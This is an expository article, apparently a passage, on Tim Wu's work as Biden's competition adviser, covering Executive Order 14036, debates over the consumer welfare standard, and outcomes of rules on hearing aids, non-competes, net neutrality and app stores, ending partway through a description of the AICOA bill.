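# Tim Wu in the Biden White House: competition policy from 2021 to 2023 and its legacy for AI

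## The ideas Wu brought to the White House, to March 2021

Tim Wu is a professor at Columbia Law School who served from March 2021 to January 2023 as President Joe Biden's Special Assistant for Technology and Competition Policy. He was a principal author of Executive Order 14036, "Promoting Competition in the American Economy", which asked more than a dozen federal agencies to promote competition in the industries they oversee. Biden signed it on July 9, 2021, and President Donald Trump revoked it on August 13, 2025. Wu had published the order's main ideas, or presented them to Congress, before he took the job.

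Wu first became known for his work in telecommunications law, where he coined the term "net neutrality" for the principle that internet providers should give users equal access to everything online. His CV also lists two years as a senior advisor at the Federal Trade Commission, a stint in the New York Attorney General's office, and a clerkship with Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the school of antitrust thought that Wu later set out to overturn.

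### Antitrust law, its enforcers and the White House

Antitrust law is the US law against cartels, monopolization and harmful mergers. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolization and agreements that restrain trade. The Clayton Act of 1914, which Congress strengthened in 1950, bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition. The Federal Trade Commission Act, also passed in 1914, bans "unfair methods of competition". Their wording is short and general, so judges have settled most of what it means in practice.

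Two federal bodies enforce these laws. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division answers to the president and can bring both criminal and civil cases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares the civil work, but it is an independent agency, which by law acts apart from the White House.

Wu worked at the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House office that coordinates economic policy among the departments but has no enforcement role. Brian Deese, its director under Biden, told Ritholtz in *Brian Deese on Antitrust and Promoting Economic Competition* that an executive order created the NEC in the early 1990s.

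An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can tell agencies how to use powers they already have, but it cannot amend a statute, create new powers or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The next president can revoke it with another order. The White House's *Executive Order 13725* (2016), which Barack Obama signed that April, required agencies to use their existing authority to promote competition. They had to send the NEC's director a list of possible actions within 30 days, recommend specific ones with timelines within 60 days, and report twice a year after that. The order strongly encouraged independent agencies to comply but did not require them to. A closing clause denies anyone the right to sue over the order.

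A 17-page brief on declining competition from Obama's economic advisers accompanied his 2016 order, according to ProMarket's *The White House Acknowledges the U.S. Has a Concentration Problem*. Abbott (2016), in *A Presidential Nod to Procompetitive Regulatory Reform*, found the order promising at first glance but wanted substance, not just symbolism. His concern was reasonable, if only because Obama had nine months left in office, hardly enough time to write a major rule. Wu later credited the Obama team with starting the effort that he tried to make permanent.

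### The consumer welfare standard

For much of the twentieth century, judges read antitrust law as having several purposes, some of them political. In the 1945 Alcoa case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that Congress had wanted to preserve an economy of small producers even at some cost. Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, argued in 1966 that the Congress of 1890 had only one goal, consumer welfare. The Supreme Court adopted his phrase in 1979. Under the consumer welfare standard, judges assess business conduct by its harm to consumers, in practice often by its effect on prices.

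Wu wanted to reverse this 40-year turn. In a 2023 talk that ProMarket transcribed, he compared the job to turning an aircraft carrier. He had set out the argument in an article for Competition Policy International's *Hipster Antitrust* (2018), a Facebook-sponsored collection of essays for and against the new movement. He wrote that Bork's history was wrong, and most later scholars agree. But he credited Bork with understanding that judges wanted one manageable question instead of many conflicting values. Wu argued that anyone who rejected Bork's answer had to offer one about as clear.

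Wu thought the standard had failed even on those terms. "Welfare" is abstract and nobody can measure it directly, so trials become disputes between economists, and economics, he wrote, "does not yield answers, but arguments". Because higher prices are the easiest harm to prove, enforcers tend to pursue price-fixing and mergers between direct competitors. They neglect slower innovation, worse quality and the exclusion of newcomers, which may do more harm.

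The best reply to Wu came from Melamed and Petit (2018), who shared some of his discontent. In *Before “After Consumer Welfare”*, they denied that courts maximize anything. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant's conduct was not competition on the merits and that it created or increased market power. Quality and innovation count too. In 2001, the courts condemned Microsoft for raising barriers to entry, although no price increase was at issue. If plaintiffs lose too often, they argued, that is because judges fear punishing innocent firms more than they fear excusing guilty ones. Judges can correct this with stronger presumptions while keeping the consumer welfare standard. Melamed and Petit also defended the market power requirement as a filter that lets a court see at once, for example, that a McDonald's Happy Meal is not an illegal bundle.

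Other defenders in the 2018 collection, Dorsey, Rybnicek and Wright, predicted that under a looser test companies would lobby enforcers to use vague public-interest goals against their competitors. Barnett (2026), in *Antitrust Undone*, still presents the consumer welfare standard as the anchor of US antitrust, and European-style rules as a threat to innovation.

Melamed and Petit seem to be right about the theory, since the idea of consumer welfare doesn't exclude innovation or quality. Wu's claim about how courts apply the standard is stronger. By 2023 he was saying that the standard always risks becoming a requirement that plaintiffs prove a price effect, and that clear rules and presumptions mattered more than the label. This position is fairly close to what his critics had proposed.

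### Wu's submission to Congress, April 2020

In 2020 the House Judiciary Committee was investigating competition in digital markets and asked outside experts whether existing law was adequate. Wu (2020) answered in a letter that the statutes were adequate as written and that the problem was how judges now read them. He argued that Congress should pass legislation to overrule the courts, as it had when it faced the same problem in 1914 and 1950.

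His main example was the 2018 American Express case. The company had stopped merchants from steering customers toward cheaper cards, and a narrow Supreme Court majority rejected the challenge because the plaintiffs had not shown harm to merchants and cardholders taken together. Wu noted that by April 2020 a trial judge had relied on that decision to find that two travel-booking technology firms planning to merge were not competitors. The judge reasoned that a business serving two groups of customers cannot compete with a business serving one.

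**Attention markets.** Most people pay Facebook and Google no money, which is a problem for courts that look for a price. Wu argued that users give the companies their attention in exchange, and the companies resell it to advertisers. The "attentional price" of content is the amount of advertising that comes with it, which on cable television is 14 to 16 minutes an hour. Facebook began with no ads and added them once it had market power, a strategy Wu compared to predatory pricing.

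Wu would then define markets by time spent. Enforcers normally ask whether customers would switch to something else if a price rose by, say, 5 percent. That test fails when the price is zero, because a 5 percent increase leaves it at zero. Wu would instead ask which products compete for the same attention. A video service probably competes with another video service but not with an online map. Time is a rough measure, though, because a short search for a mortgage may be worth more to an advertiser than an evening of half-watched television.

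A nascent competitor is a young, unproven firm whose innovation seriously threatens an established one. Such firms often compete to replace the incumbent altogether, and the incumbent can end the threat by buying them. Judges developed the existing doctrine on potential competition for cases like a bank that might expand into the next city, where the bank's products and performance are already known. The doctrine fits nascent competitors badly because nobody knows yet what a new technology will offer or how well it will work.

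Wu asked Congress to amend the Clayton Act to cover purchases of firms "reasonably capable" of becoming a serious threat to the buyer, if there was evidence that the buyer intended to eliminate that threat. The government would not have to prove that the young firm would probably have succeeded. He limited the rule because founders and investors count on being able to sell their companies. He wrote that it would, at most, discourage a purchase by the company with the most to fear from the newcomer. Other companies could still buy the newcomer, and a dominant firm could still acquire expertise, a complementary product or a long-shot technology in an unrelated field.

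Wu's rule relies largely on the buyer's intent to separate harmful acquisitions from harmless ones. He would look for evidence of intent in testimony and internal documents, and also in conduct, such as a pattern of buying young rivals or a price that makes sense only if the buyer is paying to eliminate a competitor. But executives can learn to keep their motives out of emails. The rule could also cost investors more than Wu acknowledged, because the most threatened company has a monopoly to protect and is therefore often the highest bidder.

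Wu proposed replacing the consumer welfare standard with a **competitive process standard**. A judge would ask whether the conduct is part of competition or is meant to "suppress or even destroy" it, words that Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1918. Wu compared judges to referees, who call fouls without working out which result would make the crowd happiest. Defendants could still offer justifications, but plaintiffs would no longer have to show in every case that consumers ended up worse off.

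### A worked example

Suppose people spend 4 billion minutes a day on a dominant social network and 1 billion on all its established rivals combined. They also spend 60 million minutes a day on a two-year-old photo app that is free, has no advertising and is growing fast. The network offers to buy the app for $1 billion. The example is clearly modeled on Facebook's 2012 purchase of Instagram for the same price.

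Under the consumer welfare standard, as courts have usually applied it, the government's lawyers would struggle to block the deal and would probably fail. Users pay nothing before or after the deal. The app sells no ads, so advertisers lose no current supplier. The lawyers may argue that users will get more advertising, less privacy and less innovation, and Melamed and Petit are right that these harms count. But the lawyers would still have to persuade a judge that the app would probably have become a real competitor, and rebut the network's claim that its money and engineers will improve the app.

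The first step under Wu's proposals is to measure the market in minutes of attention, which gives the network about 79 percent and the app barely 1 percent. Because the app's share is so small, the rule on nascent competitors decides the case. The app's growth suggests that it could become a serious threat, the buyer is the firm it threatens most, and an email proposing to buy it "before it gets too big" would show intent. A judge could therefore find that the purchase suppresses competition and block it, without forecasting whether the app would have won. Wu would allow a camera maker to buy the app.

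### Competition through rules

Most of that program needed Congress. Wu's 2017 paper, *Antitrust via Rulemaking*, had examined what agencies could do under existing statutes. Antitrust enforcers usually sue one company at a time, while rulemaking lets an agency set general rules for a whole industry, and many agencies outside antitrust can write rules that promote competition. Wu said in 2023 that the White House Competition Council, the body of cabinet secretaries and agency heads created by the 2021 order, had its origins in the paper.

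Wu's favorite example was the telephone jack. American households once got their telephone from the phone company along with the service. In the 1970s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) separated the two, so that anyone could plug in their own device. This led to answering machines, fax machines and then the modem, though people had expected novelty telephones. The modem made dial-up services such as CompuServe and AOL possible and helped bring the internet into homes.

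The other example was eyeglasses. Eye doctors used to control the sale of glasses because patients often left without a copy of their prescription. A 1977 FTC rule required doctors to give patients a copy. Equitable Growth's *Executive actions to coordinate antitrust and competition policies across the federal government* credits the rule with the rise of a separate eyeglass retail industry, including Warby Parker.

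Both examples are successes chosen in hindsight, and Wu admitted that the internet does not depend on one small rule. His paper tried to explain why some such efforts work and others fail, but he conceded that no analysis of industries this complex could be definitive. In *Back to the Future of Rulemaking*, written while she was an FTC commissioner, Wilson accused supporters of competition rules of ignoring past regulatory failures.

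In November 2020 Wu and six co-authors turned the idea into a plan for the next president. Equitable Growth's *A vision for antitrust enforcement for the next administration and Congress* called for new legislation, $600 million more a year for the enforcers, and a "whole government" approach to competition, run from a new office inside the NEC. The office would promote rules that open markets and discourage rules that protect incumbents. Wu's co-authors included economists such as Carl Shapiro, who was more interested in improving the economics used in antitrust than in adopting a new standard, so this part of the program did not depend on winning the argument over consumer welfare.

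The case for the office still had critics. At the launch event, which Equitable Growth's *A new vision for antitrust enforcement in the United States* summarizes, the law professor Daniel Crane doubted that the economy as a whole, rather than particular markets, had a competition problem. Brookings' *The Biden administration should relax, not expand, centralized regulatory reviews* argued that the case for the office rested on a caricature of regulators as servants of the industries they oversee.

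### The appointment

On March 5, 2021, the White House named Wu to the National Economic Council. The post did not need Senate approval. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, described the post's focus on competition as new to the council. His brief covered noncompete clauses, agriculture and drugs as well as technology.

Burstein (2021), in *Competition Policy Gets a Top Spot in the White House*, pointed out that Wu's post did not let him direct agency staff or set their enforcement or regulatory agendas. He could coordinate, but only within limits, since the FTC and the FCC were independent and the Justice Department's independence had been a prominent issue at Merrick Garland's confirmation hearings for attorney general. Wu would also have rivals in the White House, including the budget office's regulatory reviewers, who might be wary of aggressive rules. Biden had not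 created the separate competition office that Wu and his co-authors wanted, though Burstein thought Wu's title and place in the NEC closely followed their advice.

Progressive Democrats and anti-monopoly groups welcomed the choice, having campaigned against appointees who had worked for technology companies or their law firms. The Times report described it as a sign that Biden meant to confront Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Critics of the movement saw Wu's appointment as part of a wider program. *American Precautionary Antitrust* (2022), published by ITIF, a think tank that defends the consumer welfare standard, discussed Wu's advocacy of rulemaking alongside the FTC's plans for competition rules. Crane (2024) wrote of "committed neo-Brandeisians", who share Brandeis's hostility to concentrated private power, running the Antitrust Division, the FTC and White House competition policy.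 In March 2021, Biden had chosen Wu for the White House but had not yet named nominees to lead either enforcement agency.

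## How the July 2021 competition order worked

White House staff began serious work on the order after Wu arrived in March 2021, and Biden signed it on July 9. *Executive Order 14036* (2021) declared a policy, listed statutes that agencies could use to pursue it, created a council to keep pressure on the agencies, and assigned what his staff counted as 72 tasks. Since an executive order cannot create new powers, its effect depended on what Congress had already authorized each agency to do and on whether the president could command its head.

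### The policy and its legal basis

Biden wrote in section 1 that excessive concentration threatens "the welfare of workers, farmers, small businesses, startups, and consumers". Consumers come last in that list, and the order never mentions the consumer welfare standard, even to reject it. Biden could not have abolished the standard anyway, because judges decide what the antitrust statutes require. Wu accepted this limit. In the 2023 talk that ProMarket transcribed, he said aims such as protecting democracy belonged more in the "preamble" to antitrust policy than in the test a court applies to a case.

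Section 2 gives the legal argument for a whole-of-government competition policy, one that uses every agency with relevant powers and not only the two antitrust enforcers. Biden called the antitrust laws "a first line of defense" and named nine industry-specific statutes that also protect competition, in fields from shipping and banking to contact lenses. These statutes let agencies police unfair practices, review mergers, write rules and force companies to disclose information. He also told agencies to look at what they buy and repeal regulations that keep newcomers out.

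Some of these statutes reach further than antitrust law. The Packers and Stockyards Act of 1921 bans unfair treatment of farmers by meat and poultry companies. In an antitrust case, a farmer would have to show harm to competition in a whole market. The Agriculture Department has long held that mistreating one farmer is enough to violate the 1921 act. Several federal appeals courts have rejected that interpretation, but Biden asked the department to consider reinforcing it.

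### Commands and encouragements

Section 5 of the order assigns tasks to officials. Its wording varies with the president's power over each official and how firmly the White House wanted to commit.

| Wording | Official | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Shall, with a deadline | Secretary of Health and Human Services | Propose a rule on over-the-counter hearing aids within 120 days |
| Shall consider | Secretary of Agriculture | Start writing new rules against unfair treatment of farmers |
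| Is encouraged to | Attorney General and FTC chair | Enforce the antitrust laws "fairly and vigorously" |
| Is encouraged to consider | FTC chair | Work with the other commissioners on a rule to curtail unfair non-compete clauses |

A president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, but under the law as it stood in 2021, he could remove an FTC commissioner only for cause. Biden could therefore ask the FTC to act but not order it to. The FTC's chair also needed a majority of the commissioners to adopt a rule. The same was true at the FCC, which Biden encouraged to restore net neutrality rules. The FCC then had two Democrats, two Republicans and an empty seat (Wall Street Journal, 2021).

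Biden also only "encouraged" the Attorney General, even though he is a cabinet member, probably because presidents by custom do not direct the Justice Department's enforcement decisions. The word "shall" often required less of a department than it suggests. The Secretary of Agriculture, for example, could have considered new rules for farmers, decided against them, and still complied. The firmest commands named a product and a date. One was for the hearing-aid rule, and another gave the Transportation Department 45 days to propose requiring airlines to refund baggage fees when luggage arrives very late. Nobody could sue a department for missing its date, because Biden's order ended with the same kind of clause as Obama's.

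### The Competition Council

The White House Competition Council was supposed to make up for this weakness. The NEC's director chaired the Council, which also included eight cabinet members and the head of the office that reviews regulations. The chair also had to invite the heads of five other agencies, including the FTC and the FCC. Each member had 30 days to name a senior official to lead competition work. The Council was to meet about every six months and had no budget of its own. It could not discuss current or planned enforcement actions, which kept cabinet members out of decisions about which companies to sue.

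The Council could not overrule an agency. Its main leverage was the prospect of reporting to the president. The order does not require the president to attend, but Wu said in Columbia Law School's *How to Change 40 Years of Policy in 22 Months* that he and his colleagues persuaded Biden to meet the cabinet on competition every six months. He explained that people take things more seriously when they have a meeting with the president coming up. Brian Deese led the first meeting, in September 2021, and Biden attended the second, in January 2022.

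Bharat Ramamurti, the NEC's deputy director, gave a similar explanation in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Competition Policy Conversation with Bharat Ramamurti* (2024). He said a cabinet secretary may have thirty things to think about in a day, ten of them urgent, and competition is rarely one of the ten. A scheduled presentation to the president forces the department's staff to have some progress to report.

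Wu thought that agencies also left powers unused because they feared angering the industries they regulated. When officials told him that a step he proposed would be like standing on a landmine, he recalled answering, "We'll stand on the landmine for you." Liquor companies matter a great deal to the officials who regulate alcohol, but the White House hears complaints from everyone and could tell the distillers to wait their turn. The landmine approach, as Wu called it, made sense politically and protected agencies from lobbying, but it could not help them in court.

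Ramamurti's best evidence for the Council's influence is a rule that was not among the 72 initiatives. The Transportation Department required federally funded electric-vehicle chargers to serve different makes of car, and Tesla began opening its network. Ramamurti attributed this requirement largely to the order. He had helped write the order, so he had an interest in crediting it, but Wu described the rule in much the same way.

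Wu was less satisfied with the Council as an institution. In 2023 he described it as "sort of thrown together", with staff borrowed from the NEC. He still wanted a permanent competition office in the White House, as he and his co-authors had proposed in 2020.

### Wu's part in the drafting

Wu's influence is clearest in the part of section 1 about the large internet platforms. There, Biden promised to enforce antitrust law against problems including those arising from "the acquisition of nascent competitors", "unfair competition in attention markets" and "the aggregation of data".

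The mention of attention markets is the clearest sign of Wu's influence. The term was still unusual in 2021, and he had put the idea to Congress the year before. Nascent competitors were also a theme of his 2020 submission, but he had developed that idea with his co-author Hemphill in *Nascent Competitors*. The phrase is also older than their work, as the appeals court in the Microsoft case wrote of "nascent, albeit unproven, competitors" in 2001. The reference to data is weak evidence, because nearly every critic of the platforms was worried about data by 2021.

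The order contains Wu's diagnosis without his main remedies, which only Congress could enact.

Wu was a principal author of the order, as people usually say, but many of its 72 initiatives probably came from officials whose names are not public. The Wall Street Journal called him "a key architect" and reported that he had also helped write Obama's similar order of 2016. A senior White House official told the paper that Wu's vision was central, but that the order also matched Biden's campaign promises. The official said Wu and others asked the agencies for ideas and suggested some of their own. Ramamurti recalled that his team met with essentially every relevant agency to work out what it could do and how soon. NYU's *The Biden White House Ramps up Antitrust Enforcement and Reform* names Deese, Wu and Ramamurti as the NEC officials responsible for carrying out the policy. The plan for a White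 House competition office came from the 2020 report, which Wu wrote with Bill Baer, Fiona Scott Morton and others, according to Equitable Growth.

### The memo and the pitch to Biden

The order was one part of a larger plan. Wu's team had an internal memo called "the grand unified theory of antitrust revival", a title he later admitted was goofy. Speaking from memory in 2023, he thought it had about five points, and he described four:

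- The president should state the country's antitrust policy himself, as Theodore Roosevelt and Franklin Roosevelt had done.
- Agencies outside antitrust should use their own competition powers, under the Council's coordination.
- The president should appoint enforcers who believed in the program, and the White House should place competition experts in other agencies.
- The administration should pay attention to antitrust when it chose judges.

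By Wu's account, the first two points went well. On the third, Biden appointed Lina Khan to lead the FTC and Jonathan Kanter to lead the Antitrust Division, but the White House got only partway with the other agencies. The fourth point went worst. Binyamin Appelbaum of the New York Times, who was interviewing Wu, said that Biden had not nominated a single judge with discernible antitrust experience. Wu disputed this, saying there had been at least one or a few, though he could not remember all the names. He conceded that Biden's appointments did not match Ronald Reagan's of Bork, Posner and Frank Easterbrook. Judicial appointments turned out to matter because judges would decide whether the FTC could write competition rules.

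Wu told Columbia Law School that Biden had not been "an antitrust true believer" in Congress. But Biden thought that too much wealth and power had moved to the coasts and to a small elite, and Wu presented competition policy as a way to address this. Technical arguments about efficiency would not have worked, because Biden wanted to know what a policy meant for people in Scranton, the Pennsylvania city where he was born. Wu told him about a waitress at Denny's who cannot take a better offer from the diner across the street because she has signed a non-compete agreement. Biden became passionate about the subject, according to Wu, and the White House came to describe competition as a pillar of his economic program.

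### Hearing aids

Americans generally had to buy hearing aids through an audiologist or another licensed seller, who tested their hearing and fitted the device. A few manufacturers dominated the market. Wu put the price of a pair at about $3,000 and the cost of the components at perhaps $500. As with eyeglasses, his remedy was to separate the product from the professional who controlled its sale.

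Congress had already told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, in 2017 to create a category of hearing aids that people could buy over the counter. The FDA was supposed to propose a rule by August 2020 but missed the deadline. Biden's order set a new deadline of November 6, 2021, 120 days after he signed it. The FDA published its proposal in October 2021 and a final rule in August 2022. Stores could sell the devices to adults with mild to moderate hearing loss starting in October 2022.

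Ramamurti said in January 2024 that people could now buy a hearing aid for a few hundred dollars at Best Buy or CVS. He estimated that only about 7 million of the 40 million Americans with mild to moderate hearing loss had one, and he expected a big increase. Lower prices do not guarantee that increase, since some people avoid hearing aids for other reasons. Wu had hoped that consumer electronics companies such as Apple would enter the market. In September 2024 the FDA authorized Apple software that turns AirPods Pro into a hearing aid.

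The rule is still in force because it rests on the 2017 statute, not on the order, which Trump revoked. The order deserves only part of the credit, since Congress had already made the decision and Wu traced the effort back to the Obama years. Biden and his staff ended a delay, which was worth doing because the FDA was already almost a year late.

### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars employees from working for a competitor after they leave, usually for a set time or within a set area. Wu later said that "we suggested that the FTC ban noncompete contracts", but the order's wording is more cautious. In it, Biden encouraged the FTC chair to "consider working with the rest of the Commission" on rules to "curtail the unfair use" of these agreements.

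The FTC went further than that wording. In January 2023 it proposed to ban nearly all non-competes, and in April 2024 it adopted the ban by three votes to two. The rule would have covered about 30 million workers and canceled most existing agreements, except those of senior executives.

The FTC's power to write competition rules was disputed. Section 6(g) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the agency make rules to carry out the act. Supporters argued that the FTC could therefore define "unfair methods of competition" by rule. Opponents argued that section 6(g) covers only the agency's own procedures. A federal appeals court in Washington sided with the FTC in 1973. In 1975 Congress set out a detailed procedure for consumer protection rules but did not settle the question for competition rules. The FTC hardly ever tried to write competition rules.

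Crane (2024), in *The Radical Challenge to the Antitrust Order*, expected the FTC's non-compete rule to face legal trouble because it displaced a very old body of case law. English courts had ruled on non-competes since at least 1414 and had judged them by their reasonableness since at least the eighteenth century. Crane also thought judges might invoke the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance.

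In July 2024 a federal judge in Philadelphia found that the FTC probably had the authority. On August 20 Judge Ada Brown in Dallas ruled that it did not, and that the ban was also unreasonably broad. She set the rule aside nationwide, two weeks before it would have taken effect. Crane (2025), in *Neo-Brandeis Goes to Washington*, gave the rule "grim future prospects". On September 5, 2025, the FTC, by then under Republican control, dropped its appeal. Its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the rule in 2024.

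As a result, no appeals court decided whether the FTC could issue the ban. The agency turned to suing individual employers, starting that week with the pet-cremation company Gateway Services. *The End of Antimonopoly?* (2025), a newsletter from the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, reported that supporters of the ban had moved their campaign to the states.

Biden supported both initiatives, but his support counted for little in court. They ended differently mainly because Congress had ordered the hearing-aid rule, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that the FDA lacked authority to issue it. The non-compete ban depended on a disputed reading of a few words in a 1914 law. It also affected employers in almost every industry, many of whom had reason to sue, whereas the hearing-aid rule threatened a handful of manufacturers and the people who sold their products.

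### The dispute over competition rules

Christine Wilson, then a Republican FTC commissioner, published a general case against competition rules on July 8, 2021, the day before Biden signed the order. In *Hey, I've Seen This One*, Wilson (2021) warned that Congress and the courts punish the FTC when it exceeds its powers. That April the Supreme Court had unanimously ruled that the agency could not use one section of its statute to recover money for consumers, and she was puzzled that it would now risk relying on "even more tenuous authority". The Dallas ruling later supported her on this point.

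In his 2023 talk, Wu defended rules on practical grounds and did not discuss the statute. When many companies do the same harmful thing, he argued, suing them one at a time takes too long. His examples were non-competes and settlements in which a drug maker pays a generic rival to stay off the market. The FTC had fought these settlements case by case for years, and Wu thought a rule might have resolved the issue much sooner. Wilson had already objected that rules are slow too. The FTC had needed more than five years to amend its rule on contact lenses. It later wrote the non-compete ban in 15 months, which shows that a determined agency can move faster than she feared, but the ban failed in court.

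Wilson was thinking mainly of past regulatory failures in transport. The Civil Aeronautics Board had kept air fares high. When railroads developed cheaper freight cars, the Interstate Commerce Commission would not let them cut their prices, in order to protect trucks and barges. Congress eventually abolished both agencies, and Biden, as a senator, had voted to deregulate both industries. Wilson cited an estimate from Wu's own paper on rulemaking that airline deregulation brought benefits of $14.9 billion a year.

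These examples hurt Wu's case less than Wilson supposed. Both agencies controlled prices and shielded established companies, while the rules Wu liked best, such as the one on telephone jacks, let new companies in. In his order, Biden also told agencies to repeal regulations that create unnecessary barriers to entry. Wilson's argument about foresight was better, because Wu's method requires officials to find a clear boundary between two products, and technology can move that boundary. The railroad regulators began with one industry and ended up supervising trucks, barges and pipelines as well.

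Crane objected to bright-line rules in general. Judges decide most antitrust cases under the rule of reason, weighing the effects of the particular conduct. Reformers complain that defendants nearly always win such cases. Crane answered that this is true mostly of disputes between manufacturers and their own dealers. Between 2001 and 2020 the government won 65 percent of the merger challenges that went to court, where it had to prove its case in much the same way as under the rule of reason. In his view the greater obstacle is the set of rules that favor defendants, such as a monopolist's broad right to refuse to deal with competitors. If so, reformers should want more weighing of effects, and pressing for strict prohibitions might provoke judges into creating more bright-line rules that favor defendants.

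Wu favored presumptions that judges could adjust as they learned from cases, a softer position than the one Crane attacked. Crane's criticism applies more directly to the non-compete ban, which left judges almost nothing to weigh.

The remaining objection was to the president's role. Ever since Richard Nixon reportedly ordered the Justice Department to drop an appeal against a company that had pledged money to the Republican convention, lawyers of both parties have tried to keep politics out of antitrust. Crane feared that the FTC would lose its independence if it coordinated policy with other parts of government. He also warned that the Supreme Court precedent protecting commissioners from dismissal was "hanging by a thread", and that a defeat over rulemaking might help to overturn it.

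Wu replied that a president should set the general direction and stay out of individual cases. He said antitrust had become too technical and too distant from elected officials, and the public needed to see that the government would stand up to private power. The Council's ban on discussing enforcement follows this distinction, but the ban does not cover rules, and a rule can affect far more companies than a lawsuit.

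It is hard to show that Biden's encouragement changed what the FTC did. Khan had argued for competition rules in a 2020 article with Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, and The Wall Street Journal pointed out that in the order Biden was asking her for rules she already favored. Biden influenced the agency more by making her its chair in June 2021 than by signing the order three weeks later. Trump also chose a new chair, Ferguson, in 2025, and the FTC stopped defending the noncompete ban.

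## Technology companies, Congress and Wu's departure, July 2021 to January 2023

In section 1 of the order, Biden accused "a small number of dominant Internet platforms" of shutting out newcomers and exploiting personal data. In response, he ordered two departments to study technology companies, but any binding rules for those companies had to come from agencies that he only encouraged to act.

### The technology tasks and their outcomes

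| Task | Official | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on unfair data collection and surveillance | FTC chair (encouraged) | The FTC asked for public comments in August 2022 but never proposed a rule |
| Rules on unfair competition in major internet marketplaces | FTC chair (encouraged) | The FTC proposed no rule and sued Amazon in September 2023 |
| Net neutrality rules | FCC chair (encouraged) | The FCC adopted rules in 2024; an appeals court threw them out in 2025 |
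| Portable financial data | Director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (encouraged) | The bureau adopted a rule in 2024; a judge blocked it in 2025 |
| Study of mobile app stores | Secretary of Commerce (ordered) | The department published it in February 2023, almost seven months late |
| Report on large technology firms in consumer finance | Secretary of the Treasury (ordered) | The department published it in November 2022, about seven months late |

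Restoring net neutrality, the principle Wu had named, was the task closest to his own work. In 2015 the FCC adopted rules that stopped internet providers from blocking, slowing or favoring particular sites, and it repealed them in 2017. Its members were later split two against two, and according to JD Supra's *Sixth Circuit Blocks Net Neutrality*, the Democrats lacked the votes to restore the rules until the Senate confirmed Anna Gomez in September 2023.

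The FCC adopted new rules in April 2024. Two months later, the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An appeals court suspended the rules that August. Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) quotes the judges as saying that net neutrality was likely "a major question requiring clear congressional authorization". On January 2, 2025, a second panel of the same court unanimously struck the rules down. JURIST's *US appeals court overturns FCC decision reinstating net neutrality rules* (2025) reported the panel's holding that internet providers offer "information services", which the FCC cannot regulate in this way. The long vacancy may have been decisive, because a court would probably have upheld the rules in 2022 by deferring to the FCC, as another appeals court did with the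 earlier rules in 2016.

Work on portable financial data began in 2016, long before the order, according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*. The final rule would have required banks to send a customer's transaction records, free of charge, to any app the customer authorized, making it easier to switch banks or try new services. Banks sued, and under Trump the bureau refused to defend the rule, so a trade group for financial technology companies defended it instead. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred enforcement while the bureau reconsidered the rule. He thought the banks were likely to show that the bureau had exceeded its authority, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Halts Implementation of CFPB's Open Banking Rule* (2025). By August 2026 the bureau had sent a replacement to the White House for review, according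 to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). It was still unsettled whether banks could charge for the data.

The two studies were easier to complete because they were not binding. Treasury concluded that new firms had brought both more competition and new risks to consumer finance, and recommended closer supervision of their partnerships with banks. Commerce gave the app study to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA (2023) found that consumers mostly have to get apps through Apple and Google, and that both companies hold developers back with technical limits and slow, opaque reviews. It said the stores might offer tighter security, but that the drawbacks far outweighed the benefits. It wanted users to be able to install apps from other sources and developers to be able to use other payment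 systems.

NTIA acknowledged that its proposals would probably need new legislation and more antitrust cases, but the Congress that had been considering such legislation had ended by the time the report appeared. If the Commerce Department had met its July 2022 deadline, the report would have come out while senators were still deciding whether to vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U.S. Chamber Responds to NTIA Report on Mobile Application Market* (2023), accused the agency of trying to "breathe life into deeply flawed legislative efforts".

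### Wu, Khan and Kanter

The press often treated Wu, Khan and Kanter as running a single campaign. McCabe called them a "troika" in *An architect of Biden's antitrust push Is leaving the White House*. At the 2023 talk that ProMarket transcribed, Binyamin Appelbaum joked that the American people had hired the three as their antitrust law firm.

Khan and Kanter ran investigations and decided which companies to sue, while Wu advised the president, helped write policy and pressed other departments to use their powers. Section 4(d) of the order kept enforcement cases off the Council's agenda, and Wu's post gave him no authority over prosecutors. A call from the White House about a pending case would also have helped the defendant argue that the case was political.

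Agencies could still discuss cases with each other. In section 3 of his executive order, Biden encouraged agencies with overlapping powers to share information and cooperate on mergers. Wu gave the example of Lockheed Martin's attempt to buy the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, on which the FTC worked to some degree with the Defense Department. Lockheed abandoned the deal in February 2022.

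The main technology cases owed little to Wu directly. Trump's enforcers had filed the first big suits against Google and Facebook in 2020. Khan's FTC sued in 2022 to stop Meta from buying a maker of virtual-reality fitness apps and Microsoft from buying the game company Activision, but failed to stop either deal. Kanter sued to break up Google's advertising technology business three weeks after Wu left. The government won that case, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge rejected the breakup that month. Wu told McCabe that he was happy with how aggressive Khan and Kanter had been.

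### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

Wu and Biden wanted Congress to pass a set of technology antitrust laws. The most important was the American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA), a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican. It would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depend on those platforms.

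Sykes (2022), in *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, analyzed the bill for Congress's research service. Klobuchar's May 2022 draft covered platforms that met three conditions:

- The platform had at least 50 million monthly users, or 100,000 monthly business users, in the United States.
- Its owner had annual sales or a market value above $550 billion, or a billion monthly users worldwide.
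- It was a "critical trading partner", meaning that it could restrict a business's access to its own customers.

Depending on how courts read the last condition, the list might have included Google Search, Amazon's marketplace, Apple's App Store, Facebook, Windows and TikTok.

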